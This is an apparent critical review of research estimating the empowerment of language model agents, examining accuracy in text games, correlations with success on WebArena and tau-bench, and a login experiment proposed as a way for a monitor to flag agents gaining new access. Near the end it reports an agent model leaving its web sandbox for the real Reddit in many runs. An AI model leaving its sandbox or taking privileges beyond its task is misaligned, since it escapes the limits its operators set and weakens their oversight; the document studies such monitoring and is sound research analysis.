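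A simpler calculation treats errors at different steps as independent. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) uses this assumption but notes that it needn't hold, since a wrong prediction can influence later decisions. At WebShop's 79% accuracy per step, the chance of nine correct predictions in a row would be 12%, and at TextWorld's 71% it would be about 4%. Yet when actions from the TextWorld simulation were used in the real game, they worked 92% as often as usual. Exact matching counts a harmless rewording as an error, and many real errors don't affect the task.

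A simulator's accumulated errors can make an empowerment estimate too low. Suppose an agent clicks four links equally often, and each leads to a different page where the agent stays. The click carries 2 bits of information about the agent's page at any later step. If the simulator has a 10% chance at each step of losing the correct page, and from then on shows one of the four at random, the click carries only 0.28 bits about the simulated page after nine steps.

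Simulator errors can also make the estimate too high. If all four links are broken but the simulator generates a different page for each, those pages stay in its input and later predictions will tend to agree with them. The estimate may then stay near 2 bits at every distance, although the true value is zero.

Estimates of potential empowerment are particularly vulnerable to such inventions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how planning programs exploit errors in a world model by choosing paths that look valuable but would fail in reality. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm would similarly give more weight to actions whose predicted outcomes are easy to tell apart, even if the simulator made those outcomes up. An estimate of effective empowerment uses the agent's own choices, which don't depend on these errors if the simulation covers only one step.

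#### Writing the environment as a program

A language model can write down the whole environment once, as a program or a table of states, actions and probabilities, instead of predicting one page at a time. If the environment is small enough, one can then calculate empowerment exactly, at least for the environment as written. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithful such descriptions are by having five models describe 34 situations, each involving one or more people or AI systems.

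Nine of the situations were simple games for which the researchers had written a reference version. Of the models' 135 descriptions of these games, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The most common problem was added detail. For example, Claude Opus 5 described one bidding game with 101 states, partly because it added bids that the instructions had ruled out. Extra choices with distinct results would raise potential empowerment.

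In open-ended situations, four of the five models mostly left out things that the researchers expected, which would tend to lower the empowerment estimate. The models also disagreed about chance. Djaffal and colleagues compared 11 descriptions by Claude Opus 5 with 11 by GPT-5.6 Sol, and found random outcomes in ten of the first set but only one of the second. This difference can matter a great deal, because unreliable actions lower potential empowerment.

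The name of a country could change the result. In one scenario, a robot arranges seating for a corporate dinner where the host and the venue disagree about separating men and women. When the prompt named Saudi Arabia, Qwen's description had five possible endings and GPT's had two. If an agent could reliably choose among all the endings, its empowerment would be 2.32 bits in Qwen's description and 1 bit in GPT's.

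Djaffal and colleagues conclude that any measure of empowerment would inherit such errors, although they didn't calculate empowerment. Their comparison may exaggerate the problem, because it also penalises legitimate differences in detail. Splitting one state into two doesn't change the mutual information if the agent's actions don't affect which of the two occurs. Anyone using this approach could have the model describe the environment several times and report how much the estimates vary.

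### Predicting useful combinations in Little Alchemy 2

A world model for empowerment doesn't have to be a language model. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, studied language models playing Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of 259,560 possible combinations work. The study's empowerment values came from a neural network that Brändle and colleagues had built for earlier research on human players.

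The network predicts whether two elements, A and B, will combine and what they will produce. The value of trying the combination is

E(A, B) = P(A and B combine) × Σ P(result is i) × E(i)

where the sum runs over all elements, and E(i) reflects how many further combinations element i makes possible. For example, the element "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. Suppose a combination has a 50% chance of working and, if it works, is equally likely to produce an element worth 80 or one worth 10. Its value is 0.5 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10) = 22.5.

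This value is closer to an expected number of future options than to mutual information, and it isn't measured in bits. Like potential empowerment, it is higher when more outcomes are reachable and lower when actions are unreliable. Pan and colleagues also adjusted the values during play, raising those of elements that had just produced something new and slightly lowering those of elements that had failed.

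They then tested whether these values, along with a measure of how rarely a player had used each element, predicted which elements the player chose. This shows whether a player seeks out elements with many uses, not how much influence the player has. Human players clearly sought out such elements, but GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models gave almost no weight to the empowerment values and mostly favoured elements they had seldom used. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 gave the empowerment values more weight than people did. In 500 attempts, o1 discovered 177 elements on average, people 42, GPT-4o 35, the larger Llama model 25 and the smaller one 9.

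Pan and colleagues also looked for the same values inside the larger Llama model, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into features. The feature that best matched how rarely an element had been used was in layer 2 (correlation 0.73), and the one that best matched the empowerment values was in layer 72 (correlation 0.55). When they switched off the layer 72 feature, the model's choices followed the empowerment values even less.

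They interpret this as the model deciding too early, before it has processed empowerment. This interpretation is uncertain because a model produces its answer only after the last layer, so layer 72 can still influence it. But the correlation suggests that the model had some information about which elements were useful, even though it relied on it little when choosing. So a judge might be able to rank states by empowerment even if it can't give accurate values in bits.

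## How accurate are the estimates in small text games?

EELMA's loss doesn't fix the scale of its scores, so its estimates need an independent check. Song and colleagues compared them with counts in two games that have few enough states to tally.

The first game is a 5-by-5 Gridworld with four boxes. GPT-4o-mini starts in the top-left corner and has to reach a randomly chosen free square. It can move one square ("Move Left") or shift an adjacent box ("Move the Box 3 Left"), and a move into a box or off the grid changes nothing. In the first of three layouts, immovable boxes confine the agent to two squares. In the second, immovable boxes leave a route open. In the third, boxes surround the agent but it can move them.

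In the other game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the Tower of Hanoi with four disks and three rods. Each of the six commands names the rod to take the top disk from and the rod to put it on. The disks have 81 legal arrangements. Here too, an illegal move changes nothing.

### Counting the transitions

The reference values come from a tally that Song and colleagues call direct estimation. For each state s, action a and sampled future state s₊, they count how often the three occurred together and divide by how often the agent took that action in that state:

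p̂(s₊ | s, a) = N(s, a, s₊) / N(s, a)

If the agent made a certain move 40 times from one arrangement, and 30 of the sampled futures were the same later arrangement, the estimated probability of reaching that later arrangement after the move is 0.75. Putting these probabilities into the formula for mutual information gives a value in bits for each starting arrangement.

Song and colleagues label this value "ground truth" in their charts, but it's also an estimate. Suppose an agent visits a state twice, makes a different move each time and ends up in two different places. The tally gives 1 bit, even if the moves didn't affect where it ended up. *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) notes that counting overestimates mutual information on average, especially with few samples. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian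 partial information decompositions* finds that, in simulations of nerve cells, the overestimate shrinks with more samples and grows with the number of possible values.

A standard approximation for the excess in one state, in bits, is

(actions − 1) × (futures − 1) / (2 × visits × ln 2)

With 200 visits, three moves in use and ten possible futures, the excess is 0.06 bits. With six moves and 20 futures it is 0.34 bits, more than the tally's average of 0.295 bits for the Tower of Hanoi. The true excess depends on how varied the agents' moves were. To measure it, one could shuffle the recorded actions among visits to the same arrangement and count again, since any information left after shuffling would be spurious. The published formula does not correct for this excess.

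Counting is easy in Gridworld when the boxes are fixed, because the agent can occupy at most 21 squares. When the boxes can move, the agent and four interchangeable boxes can be arranged in about 266,000 ways. Runs from one starting layout reach only some of these arrangements, but they will visit many of those only a few times. The tally always gives an estimate of zero for a state visited once, so the reference can also be too low.

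### Which states score high

Song and colleagues found a strong correlation between EELMA's estimates for individual states and the tally's.

The order of the states also makes sense. An agent has very low effective empowerment when it is confined to two squares, more when there is an open route, and still more when it can move the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, arrangements with the disks spread over several rods score higher than a single stack. From a stack, the top disk can go to either of the other two rods, so one legal move conveys at most 1 bit. Every other arrangement allows three legal moves, so the limit is 1.58 bits.

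A correlation can't detect the offset described earlier, because adding the same amount to every state's estimate doesn't change the correlation. The average values and the size of the errors are more useful for this. EELMA's average was 0.149 bits in Gridworld, where counting gave 0.134, and 0.223 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, where counting gave 0.295. Ryu and colleagues had good theoretical reasons to distrust raw InfoNCE scores, but any offset in these runs was small on average. The shortfall in the Tower of Hanoi may be partly an error in the counting estimate, which tends to be too high.

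For single states, Song and colleagues report the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference from the tally. It was 0.056 bits in Gridworld and 0.158 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The Tower of Hanoi error is more than half the average value in that game, so EELMA's average over all states is more trustworthy there than its estimate for a single state.

### Valid and invalid moves

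Song and colleagues also compared the scores of individual actions. In both games, valid moves scored significantly higher on average (p < 0.001) than invalid ones, such as walking into a box or putting a large disk on a smaller one.

This depends on how far ahead the estimator looks. Suppose an agent makes each of three legal moves 30% of the time and an illegal move 10% of the time. Looking one step ahead, each legal move scores log₂(1/0.3), or 1.74 bits. The illegal move scores 3.32 bits, because it is rare and reliably leaves the disks where they are. When the estimator looks further ahead, with γ = 0.9, the order reverses. If the agent stays in whatever arrangement a legal move produces, the legal moves score about 1.43 bits each and the illegal one about 0.05, because the agent tries again after an illegal move.

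The measured gap therefore suggests that EELMA responds to lasting effects and not just to rare actions. But this test is weaker than the one for states, because Song and colleagues only compared the averages of two groups. They did not check the individual action scores, which a monitor would rely on, against counted ones.

### Rewording the observations

Both games normally describe their states in a fixed format, which makes the text almost as easy to handle as a table. To imitate ordinary language, Song and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrite each state in one or a few sentences. For Gridworld, they prompted it to be as creative as possible but keep the coordinates. For Tower of Hanoi, they prompted it to mention every disk number and alternate between words such as "rod", "peg" and "tower".

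They then ran EELMA and the tally on the reworded text. The table gives each method's average empowerment and its root-mean-square error relative to the tally on the fixed text, both in bits.

| Method | Gridworld average | Gridworld error | Hanoi average | Hanoi error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, fixed text | 0.134 | reference | 0.295 | reference |
| EELMA, fixed text | 0.149 | 0.056 | 0.223 | 0.158 |
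| Counting, reworded text | 0.011 | 0.302 | 0.082 | 0.438 |
| EELMA, reworded text | 0.155 | 0.048 | 0.025 | 0.127 |

Counting fails on reworded text because almost every sentence is new. In Gridworld its average estimate drops nearly to zero, so its error of 0.302 bits is roughly the same as from estimating zero for every state. EELMA's error on the same sentences is less than a sixth of that.

The Gridworld result is convincing, and the slight improvement over fixed text is probably due to chance. The Tower of Hanoi result is less convincing because the two figures for EELMA on reworded text conflict.

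#### Two figures that don't fit together

On reworded Hanoi text, EELMA's estimates average 0.025 bits and the reference values average 0.295, so the estimates are 0.270 bits too low on average. The root-mean-square error over the same states must be at least that large, because squaring gives large errors extra weight, but the reported figure is 0.127 bits. The other five pairs of figures in the table satisfy this rule.

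Different weights could explain the conflict. The average might count every recorded step equally, while the error counts every arrangement equally. Suppose EELMA's estimates were 0.3 bits too low in some arrangements and exact in the rest. An error of 0.127 bits would then mean that the estimates were wrong in about 15 of the 81 arrangements, and those 15 would have to contain 90% of all steps. This is unlikely with random starts and goals, although an agent that keeps repeating an illegal move could record many steps in the same arrangement.

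The error for reworded text may instead have been measured against counting on the same reworded text. In the Tower of Hanoi, this would reduce the average gap to 0.057 bits, which is compatible with an error of 0.127. In Gridworld, however, it would increase the gap to 0.144 bits, three times the reported error. Swapping the two Hanoi averages for reworded text doesn't resolve the discrepancy either, since 0.082 is still 0.213 below the reference. The figures may come from different training runs, or one of them may be a mistake. Someone with the code and the rollouts could check by recomputing both from one run.

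Song and colleagues changed their description of these results without resolving the conflict. In the 2025 version of *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, they wrote that EELMA handles varied language effectively and that the states keep their relative order. In the 2026 version, they wrote that EELMA handles varied language only partially, with substantial degradation in the Tower of Hanoi, and they dropped the claim about order. The low errors are still in the main text.

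If the estimates really do fail in the Tower of Hanoi, the wording of the state descriptions could easily explain it. Eight of the nine published Gridworld examples contain the exact coordinates, and the ninth has "origin" instead of (0, 0), so an encoder can ignore almost all the other text. The Hanoi examples are less faithful. In one, disks 4, 3, 2 and 1 become "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first", although the prompt asked for the numbers. Even when a description is correct, an encoder has to combine several phrases about which disk is on which peg to recover the state.

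Some of the loss may come from the rewording rather than from EELMA. If a rewording leaves out a disk or puts it on the wrong rod, the sentence no longer identifies the arrangement, and no method could recover the full 0.295 bits from it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy depends on how well the rewording preserves the state, but they don't report how many sentences were faulty, so readers can't tell how much of the loss comes from the rewording model and how much from the estimator.

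### Choosing and adjusting the encoder

Song and colleagues also compared three text encoders on the reworded Gridworld. With LoRA adaptation, the error was 0.054 bits for E5-small (33 million parameters), 0.045 for E5-base (110 million) and 0.034 for MiniLM (22 million). They conclude that larger encoders generally do better, and attribute MiniLM's result to its design for whole sentences. But results from only three encoders, the smallest of which did best, give little support for that conclusion about size.

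The differences are also about as large as the variation between similar runs. E5-small with LoRA had an error of 0.054 bits in this comparison and 0.056 in the test of fine-tuning methods, while the error in the main rewording test in the same game was 0.048.

How the encoder is adjusted matters more. Leaving E5-small frozen nearly doubled the error, from 0.056 to 0.107 bits. Song and colleagues suggest that other learning rates or batch sizes might prevent the collapse they saw when adjusting more of the encoder's own weights, but they did not test this.

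These comparisons cover only Gridworld, where rewording usually leaves the coordinates intact. Testing on the Tower of Hanoi would have been more informative, because a better encoder might have recovered some of the missing information there.

### Errors that both methods share

EELMA and the tally use the same rollouts, so they can agree and both be wrong about how much control the agent has. In the corridor example, an agent's first step seemed to carry 0.9 bits about its later position, mostly because its goal determined both. A tally of those runs would also give 0.9 bits. The same effect is present in the games, because their goals are random and aren't part of the estimator's input. Close agreement between EELMA and the tally can't show how large the effect is.

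Chance patterns are another source of error that EELMA and the tally can share. If EELMA memorises part of the transcripts, it will pick up some of the same coincidences that inflate the tally. Computing the tally from one half of the runs and training EELMA on the other half would remove this overlap.

The Tower of Hanoi allows a stricter test because its rules are known exactly. One could use the rules and the recorded frequency of each move in each arrangement to solve for the probability of every future arrangement. This would give the exact effective empowerment of an agent with the same average move frequencies but no goal or memory. Subtracting that value from the tally, after correcting the tally for chance, would show roughly how much of the measured information came from goals and memory. The calculation requires solving 81 linear equations for each future arrangement, with no further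 calls to a language model.

The comparison also covers only effective empowerment. In their own grid world, Ji and colleagues calculated potential empowerment for every square and found it highest in the centre, where the agent can choose from the most clearly distinguishable skills. Effective empowerment leaves out options that an agent never uses, so EELMA's accuracy in these games is not evidence that it could map potential empowerment in this way.

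Empowerment is also much harder to estimate on a website than in either game. The 81 Hanoi arrangements fall into only 14 groups if one ignores which rod is which, and each takes a line or two to describe. A WebArena page can fill 4,096 tokens and may never appear twice in exactly the same form. The web experiments also have no tally to compare the estimates with, and the text encoder used in 2026 is different from, and much larger than, any in the accuracy tests. The reworded Tower of Hanoi is the closest game test to free text with a complicated state, and its error could be 0.127 bits or more than twice that.

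## Do higher estimates mean more capable agents?

EELMA's estimates of empowerment, in bits, could be accurate and still be a poor guide to how capable an agent is. Song and colleagues support a connection with a theorem that links empowerment to reward and with experiments that compare the estimates for agents with the rewards those agents earned. The theorem guarantees very little for real language model agents, so the experiments are the main evidence.

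### The bound that EELMA adapts

The theorem comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, where it concerns a person working alongside a robot assistant. EELMA's version drops the assistant and puts the language model agent in the person's place:

√E ≤ (β / e) · J

Here E is effective empowerment, J is the agent's average discounted reward over many possible goals, and e is about 2.718. β measures how strongly the agent prefers better actions. Rearranging gives J ≥ (e / β) · √E, so for a given β, higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum average reward.

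The proof assumes that no state is more likely than another to carry a reward, and that the agent has some chance of reaching every state. It also assumes that the agent is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that its probability of choosing a sequence of actions grows exponentially with β times the expected reward. One extra point of expected reward makes the agent about 2.7 times as likely to choose a sequence if β = 1, and about 20 times as likely if β = 3. The discount factor must also be close to 1, so that the sampled future tends to lie very far ahead.

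Web tasks break at least the first two assumptions. A WebArena task rewards a particular answer or change to a site, while the number of possible pages is practically endless. An agent may be unable to restore a record it deletes, and a run ends as soon as the agent answers.

The proof also shows that the bound concerns information about the agent's goal. Far enough in the future, the agent's state no longer depends directly on where it started or what it did first. Its first actions still carry information about that future, but only because they reveal the goal, which determines where the agent spends its time. The actions therefore can't carry more information about the future than about the goal. The second half of the proof shows that an agent whose actions reveal a lot about its goal must also have a high J.

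In the earlier printer-and-lamp example, a mouse movement with no effect scored 1 bit because it revealed the goal. In the theorem's limit, all of the agent's empowerment comes from revealing the goal in this way. The theorem might explain why estimates rise with task success, but it doesn't show that successful agents have more control.

It also can't rank agents that differ in β, which measures how reliably an agent chooses better actions. If two agents both have E = 0.25, the guaranteed reward is 1.36 for the one with β = 1 and 0.14 for the more reliable one with β = 10.

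There is a further problem with J. In the appendix of *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, it isn't plain reward, but

J = average of Σ γᵗ · [ R − (1/β) · log π(a | s) ]

The second term in the bracket is a bonus for unpredictable choices. Suppose an agent keeps clicking one of four links at random forever and never earns a reward. With γ = 0.99, its bonuses add up to 100 × ln 4 / β, or about 139/β, which makes the right side of the bound about 51. Its empowerment, discounted and summed the same way, can't exceed the total entropy of its clicks, which is also about 139. The square root of that limit is about 12, well below 51, so the bound holds even though the agent earns nothing. High empowerment therefore doesn't guarantee any reward under this definition.

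### A stronger theorem with similar gaps

The bound of Ji and colleagues, for an agent that picks the best of its skills after learning a random reward function, doesn't need a distant future. If J is now the average reward that such an agent earns, and I is the mutual information between skills and future states, then

J ≥ I / (c · √(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

This is roughly 0.34 points of reward per bit. The bound holds for any set of skills, including the set that achieves potential empowerment. Ji and colleagues found that the bound is closest to the true reward when the agent has strong control over a few distinct outcomes, and becomes looser as the number of outcomes grows.

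A higher lower bound on average reward does not imply a higher average reward, as their example of two starting points shows. From the first, the agent can reliably reach either of two destinations, so its potential empowerment is 1 bit. From the second, it can aim for any of three destinations but reaches the intended one only 77% of the time, which gives 0.57 bits. Under their definition of J, the average reward is 0.80 from the first starting point and 0.95 from the second. The bound guarantees only 0.34 and 0.20, so it is correct in both cases, but the starting point with more empowerment has the lower average reward.

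When rewards are uneven, the guarantee shrinks in proportion to the square root of the smallest variance in any direction. If even one state never carries a reward, that variance is zero and the guarantee disappears. In the tasks people set on real websites, almost no page ever carries a reward.

In continuous spaces, the link can fail even without such pages. Suppose an agent can choose perfectly among 1,000 destinations that all lie within 0.001 of one point. With γ = 0.9, its empowerment is about 9 bits. But if the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the agent's choice can't change its reward by more than 0.002. The random search strings described earlier cause the same problem in text, even though text isn't continuous.

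### Changing the agent in the text games

The experiments in Gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi provide better evidence. Song and colleagues changed the agents in several ways and found a strong correlation between the versions' estimates and their average discounted rewards.

Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting had the largest effect, lowering the estimate from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. An estimate near zero means that the agent almost always made the same move in a given state or that its moves had little lasting effect, and both are true of an agent that keeps walking into the same box.

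Memory also raised the estimate in the Tower of Hanoi, from about 0.3 bits without it to about 0.4 bits when Song and colleagues gave agents their own responses from up to three previous steps. An agent that remembers its last move can avoid undoing it. But memory also lets the agent carry out a plan over several steps, which makes each action more informative about later states even if the action itself does little to bring those states about.

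Model size had a less consistent effect. Among open models, estimates rose clearly with size across the five Qwen2.5 models tested (3 to 72 billion parameters), but not in the Gemma or Llama families. Closed models generally had higher estimates than open ones, and GPT-4o had a higher estimate than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

These agents all pursued random goals that the estimator didn't receive, so part of each estimate may reflect the goals rather than the moves, as in the corridor example. The correlation in the games supports using the estimate as a proxy for success, but it doesn't show that the better agents had more influence over the game.

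#### Harder versions of the games

Song and colleagues also made the games harder by increasing the number of boxes in a 4-by-4 Gridworld from four to seven, and the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to five. As the games became harder, the agents' effective empowerment was further below a calculated maximum, and their rewards fell.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the decline came from agents making less use of their choices, not from having fewer of them. An agent has three legal moves unless all the disks are on one peg, when it has two. That is the case in 3 of the 27 arrangements with three disks but only 3 of the 243 with five, so an agent has slightly more choice per move, on average, in the harder, five-disk version.

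The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The maximum is calculated for the best mix of first moves followed by random moves, which soon blur the effect of the first. An agent that chose its later moves deliberately could exceed this "maximum". Song and colleagues suggest that people who understand the rules would lose less empowerment as the games grow, but they offer this as an intuition, not a finding.

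### Four models on four websites

WebArena is a more realistic test. Song and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four of its sites: the shop, the shop's administration panel, the code-hosting site (GitLab) and the forum (a copy of Reddit). They published exact figures for the three OpenAI models. Discounted reward gives less credit for a success the more steps it takes.

| Site | Model | Success rate | Discounted reward | Empowerment (bits) |
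|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 15.5% | 0.070 | 0.50 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 12.8% | 0.066 | 0.69 |
| Shopping | o3 | 15.0% | 0.059 | 0.55 |
| Shopping admin | GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 0.046 | 0.36 |
| Shopping admin | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 0.069 | 0.46 |
| Shopping admin | o3 | 17.0% | 0.060 | 0.36 |
| GitLab | GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 0.032 | 0.42 |
| GitLab | GPT-4o | 14.4% | 0.063 | 0.51 |
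| GitLab | o3 | 12.2% | 0.035 | 0.38 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| Reddit | o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 |

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* reports correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between discounted reward and empowerment on three of the sites, and a flat relationship in Shopping. Across all 16 pairs of model and site, the correlation is only 0.39.

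#### What the high correlations rest on

Song and colleagues label the high figures Rs, a symbol that usually stands for a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values. But neither 0.83 nor 0.94 is a possible rank correlation for three or four untied points. With four points, the possible values are 0.2 apart, so none falls between 0.8 and 1. With three, the only possible values are −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.

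The figures do match ordinary (Pearson) correlations over the three OpenAI models, which come to 0.83 for Shopping admin, 0.86 for Reddit and 0.94 for GitLab when calculated from the published values. Each high correlation therefore seems to be based on three points, with Qwen left out. If empowerment and reward were unrelated and normally distributed, three points would still give a correlation of at least 0.83 about one time in five, and at least 0.94 about one time in nine.

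On all three sites, the correlation is high because GPT-4o has both the highest reward and the highest estimate. The other two models add little support, since o3 earned more discounted reward than GPT-4o-mini in GitLab and Reddit but had a lower estimate, and their estimates in Shopping admin were nearly equal. GPT-4o also had the highest estimate in Shopping, where it solved the fewest tasks. GPT-4o may behave in a way that EELMA scores highly whether or not it is doing well.

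The pooled correlation is lower partly because the sites differ. In Shopping admin, for example, agents earned relatively high rewards but had the lowest estimates. So it makes little sense to compare one agent's estimate on one site with another's on a different site.

#### When o3 solves more tasks but scores lower

In Reddit, o3 and GPT-4o had similar success rates (17% and 14%) but very different estimates (0.39 and 0.71 bits). With about 106 runs per model, o3's small lead in success rate could easily be due to chance.

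Song and colleagues attribute such cases to the number of steps the agents take. In Reddit, o3's successful runs took 20 steps on average and GPT-4o's took 14, so the discounted reward per success was about 0.19 for o3 and 0.38 for GPT-4o. Over the 12 pairs in the table, the estimate does correlate more strongly with discounted reward (rank correlation 0.43) than with the success rate (0.10).

Even so, discounted reward explains only part of the pattern. In Reddit, o3's discounted reward was twice GPT-4o-mini's, but its empowerment estimate was slightly lower. Step count doesn't explain GitLab well either. o3's successful runs there averaged 15 steps and GPT-4o's averaged 18, yet o3 earned less discounted reward per success. That can happen if GPT-4o finished some tasks very quickly and others very slowly, because discounting gives the quickest successes the most weight.

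Over all four sites, o3 solved 99 of 655 tasks and had an average estimate of 0.42 bits, GPT-4o solved 92 and averaged 0.59 bits, and GPT-4o-mini solved 71 and averaged 0.42 bits. The most successful model had the same average estimate as the least successful one. Someone choosing an agent for work would usually care more about whether it finishes the task than whether it takes 14 steps or 20, and the estimate would have been misleading about that.

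#### The flat result in Shopping

Song and colleagues suggest that Shopping tasks depend on a different ability. An agent asked for the price range of a printer has to find the right pages and then reason about the prices. If the agents can already move around the shop easily, more empowerment won't help them reason about the prices. The estimates for Shopping are fairly high, which fits this explanation.

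But the three models hardly differed in performance. They solved 24, 28 and 29 of 187 tasks, differences well within what chance would produce. When success rate replaces discounted reward, the correlation with empowerment in Shopping is −0.99. This doesn't show that empowerment makes agents worse at shopping, and the high positive correlations on the other sites need the same caution.

#### Qwen leaves the sandbox

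Qwen2.5-32B went to addresses outside the sandbox in 43 of its 106 Reddit runs (41%), more than double the rate of any other model. Song and colleagues counted 130 visits to the real Reddit, 41 to Reddit's help site and 49 to a blank browser page. They call leaving the sandbox "jailbreaking", but attribute it largely to the model confusing the sandbox's copy of Reddit with the real website.

Such detours can raise empowerment without helping the agent complete its task. Suppose an agent on a certain page enters a command that takes it to the real Reddit 41% of the time and otherwise stays in the sandbox. If it never switches between the two later, that choice provides 0.98 bits of information about whether it will be on the real Reddit or in the sandbox. This is more than any average estimate in the table, even though changing something on the real Reddit can't complete a task in the sandbox.

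#### Old agents that mostly failed

OpenAI and Alibaba released these four models between May 2024 and April 2025. Their success rates of 5% to 17% are far below the current standard on WebArena. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent reached 58% in January 2025, and the agents of late 2026 are much more capable.

The OpenAI models failed 83% to 95% of their benchmark runs, so the estimates mostly describe agents that were lost, stuck or wrong. A stronger agent might have a higher estimate because its actions reliably lead to many different goals, or a lower one because it takes the same efficient route every time. These experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

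### Tool calls in customer service

For the 2026 version of the paper, Song and colleagues added tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to simulated customers and calls tools to help them, for example to look up a booking or change an order. In the airline environment, estimates rose with model size, as they would if empowerment tracked capability. In the retail environment, estimates fell with model size because small models made many different invalid tool calls.

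This reversal follows from the definition of empowerment. Suppose a small model makes four kinds of invalid tool call equally often, and each produces a different error message. Its calls carry 2 bits of information about the next observation. A larger model reads the order number in the conversation and always makes the correct call. Its call is completely predictable from the conversation, so it carries no information about the result. The small model therefore has higher effective empowerment over the text it receives, even though it changes nothing in the shop's records.

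If the error message repeats the invalid call, the small model's advantage grows. Measuring influence only over the shop's database would remove both effects, because invalid calls leave the database unchanged. The larger model still wouldn't get credit for always making the right call, though it might if customers' requests differ and the estimator doesn't receive them.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* advises caution with estimates for agents at "floor performance", meaning agents that hardly ever succeed. The advice is sensible, but following it requires knowing how often the agents succeed. Someone who used empowerment to avoid writing and grading tasks wouldn't know this, and might take the small models' high retail estimates as a sign of ability.

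### Is it just variety?

An agent that tries many actions and visits many pages often has high effective empowerment. If the estimate reflected only this variety, simpler statistics that need no training would work just as well. Song and colleagues therefore compared EELMA with five such statistics. The table describes each measure and gives its correlation with performance in the two environments.

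| Measure | What it captures | WebArena | tau-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| EELMA's estimate | how much actions shift the later observations | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Action entropy | how unpredictable the agent's actions are | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| Visitation entropy | how evenly the agent spreads its visits over different states | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Unique-state ratio | the share of visited states that are distinct | −0.38 | 0.60 |
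| State coverage | how much of the environment the agent visits | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Trajectory length | the number of steps in a run | −0.12 | −0.54 |

EELMA had the highest correlation with performance in both environments. The comparison with action entropy is the most useful, because action entropy is an upper limit on the information an action can carry. Action entropy was almost unrelated to performance in WebArena, and in tau-bench agents with more varied actions tended to do worse. EELMA therefore seems to measure more than unpredictable behaviour, presumably whether different actions lead to different results.

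The samples are too small to be sure that higher estimates mean more capable agents. All six tau-bench figures are values that a rank correlation over six untied pairs can take, which suggests that Song and colleagues had only six pairs of agent and environment. Chance alone produces a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.71 about 14% of the time with six pairs, and one at least as far from zero as 0.39 about as often with 16 pairs. Both calculations treat the pairs as independent, although the same few models appear repeatedly. EELMA's lead over visitation entropy in WebArena (0.39 against 0.16) could also be due to chance.

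Pooling the two tau-bench environments can also hide the reversal in retail. Suppose the estimate ranks three agents perfectly in airline and exactly backwards in retail, but every agent has a higher estimate and a higher reward in retail than any agent has in airline. The pooled rank correlation is then 0.77, even though the agent with the highest estimate in retail is the worst of the three there.

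## Does the estimate flag an agent that obtains a password?

Averages over whole runs can't show whether EELMA would detect an agent gaining access to something new. In one experiment on single actions, Song and colleagues made agents log in to a website before working on it, and compared the state-action scores for typing valid and invalid credentials.

### The login experiment

WebArena's software normally logs the agent in to the shopping administration site. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login and gave agents the site's usual 182 tasks. An agent had to open a separate page with usernames and passwords, go back to the login form and type the right pair. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* describes the credentials page as hidden, but the agent's instructions include the page's address. WebArena gives no reward for finding the page or logging in.

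GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 rollouts (75%), and these rollouts took 12 steps on average. GPT-4o-mini with the same memory never logged in. GPT-4o also never logged in without memory, but Song and colleagues ran that version only 20 times, so its true success rate could be as high as about 14%. Even that is far below 75%, so the memory clearly helped. It probably let the agent carry the password from one page to the next by repeating it in its response.

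The table shows the average score for each kind of text that GPT-4o typed.

| Typed text | Actions | Mean score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid username | 458 | 0.448 |
| Invalid username | 22 | 0.170 |
| Valid password | 244 | 0.210 |
| Invalid password | 265 | −0.152 |
| All valid entries | 702 | 0.365 |
| All invalid entries | 287 | −0.127 |

When Song and colleagues first averaged the scores within each rollout, the means were 0.268 bits for valid entries and −0.094 bits for invalid ones. Among single actions, valid entries scored significantly higher than invalid ones overall and for passwords (both p < 0.001). The difference was not significant for usernames (p = 0.32) because there were only 22 invalid usernames.

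Song and colleagues conclude that effective empowerment could help detect an agent that takes over administrator privileges or enters a restricted area, without anyone listing such behaviour in advance.

### How strong is the evidence?

Part of the overall gap between valid and invalid entries arises because usernames scored higher than passwords and make up 65% of the valid entries but only 8% of the invalid ones. If the valid group had the same share of usernames as the invalid group, its mean would fall from 0.365 to 0.23 bits, and the gap would shrink from 0.49 to 0.36 bits.

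The significance tests also treat all 989 entries as independent, although they come from at most 182 rollouts. An agent that has lost the password may type several wrong ones in a row in nearly the same situation. Averaging within rollouts reduces this problem and leaves a gap of 0.36 bits. But one rollout can contribute to both groups, and all the rollouts involve the same model on the same site.

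GPT-4o typed a valid password 244 times but logged in during only 137 rollouts, so it must sometimes have typed a valid password more than once in a rollout, or typed one without getting in.

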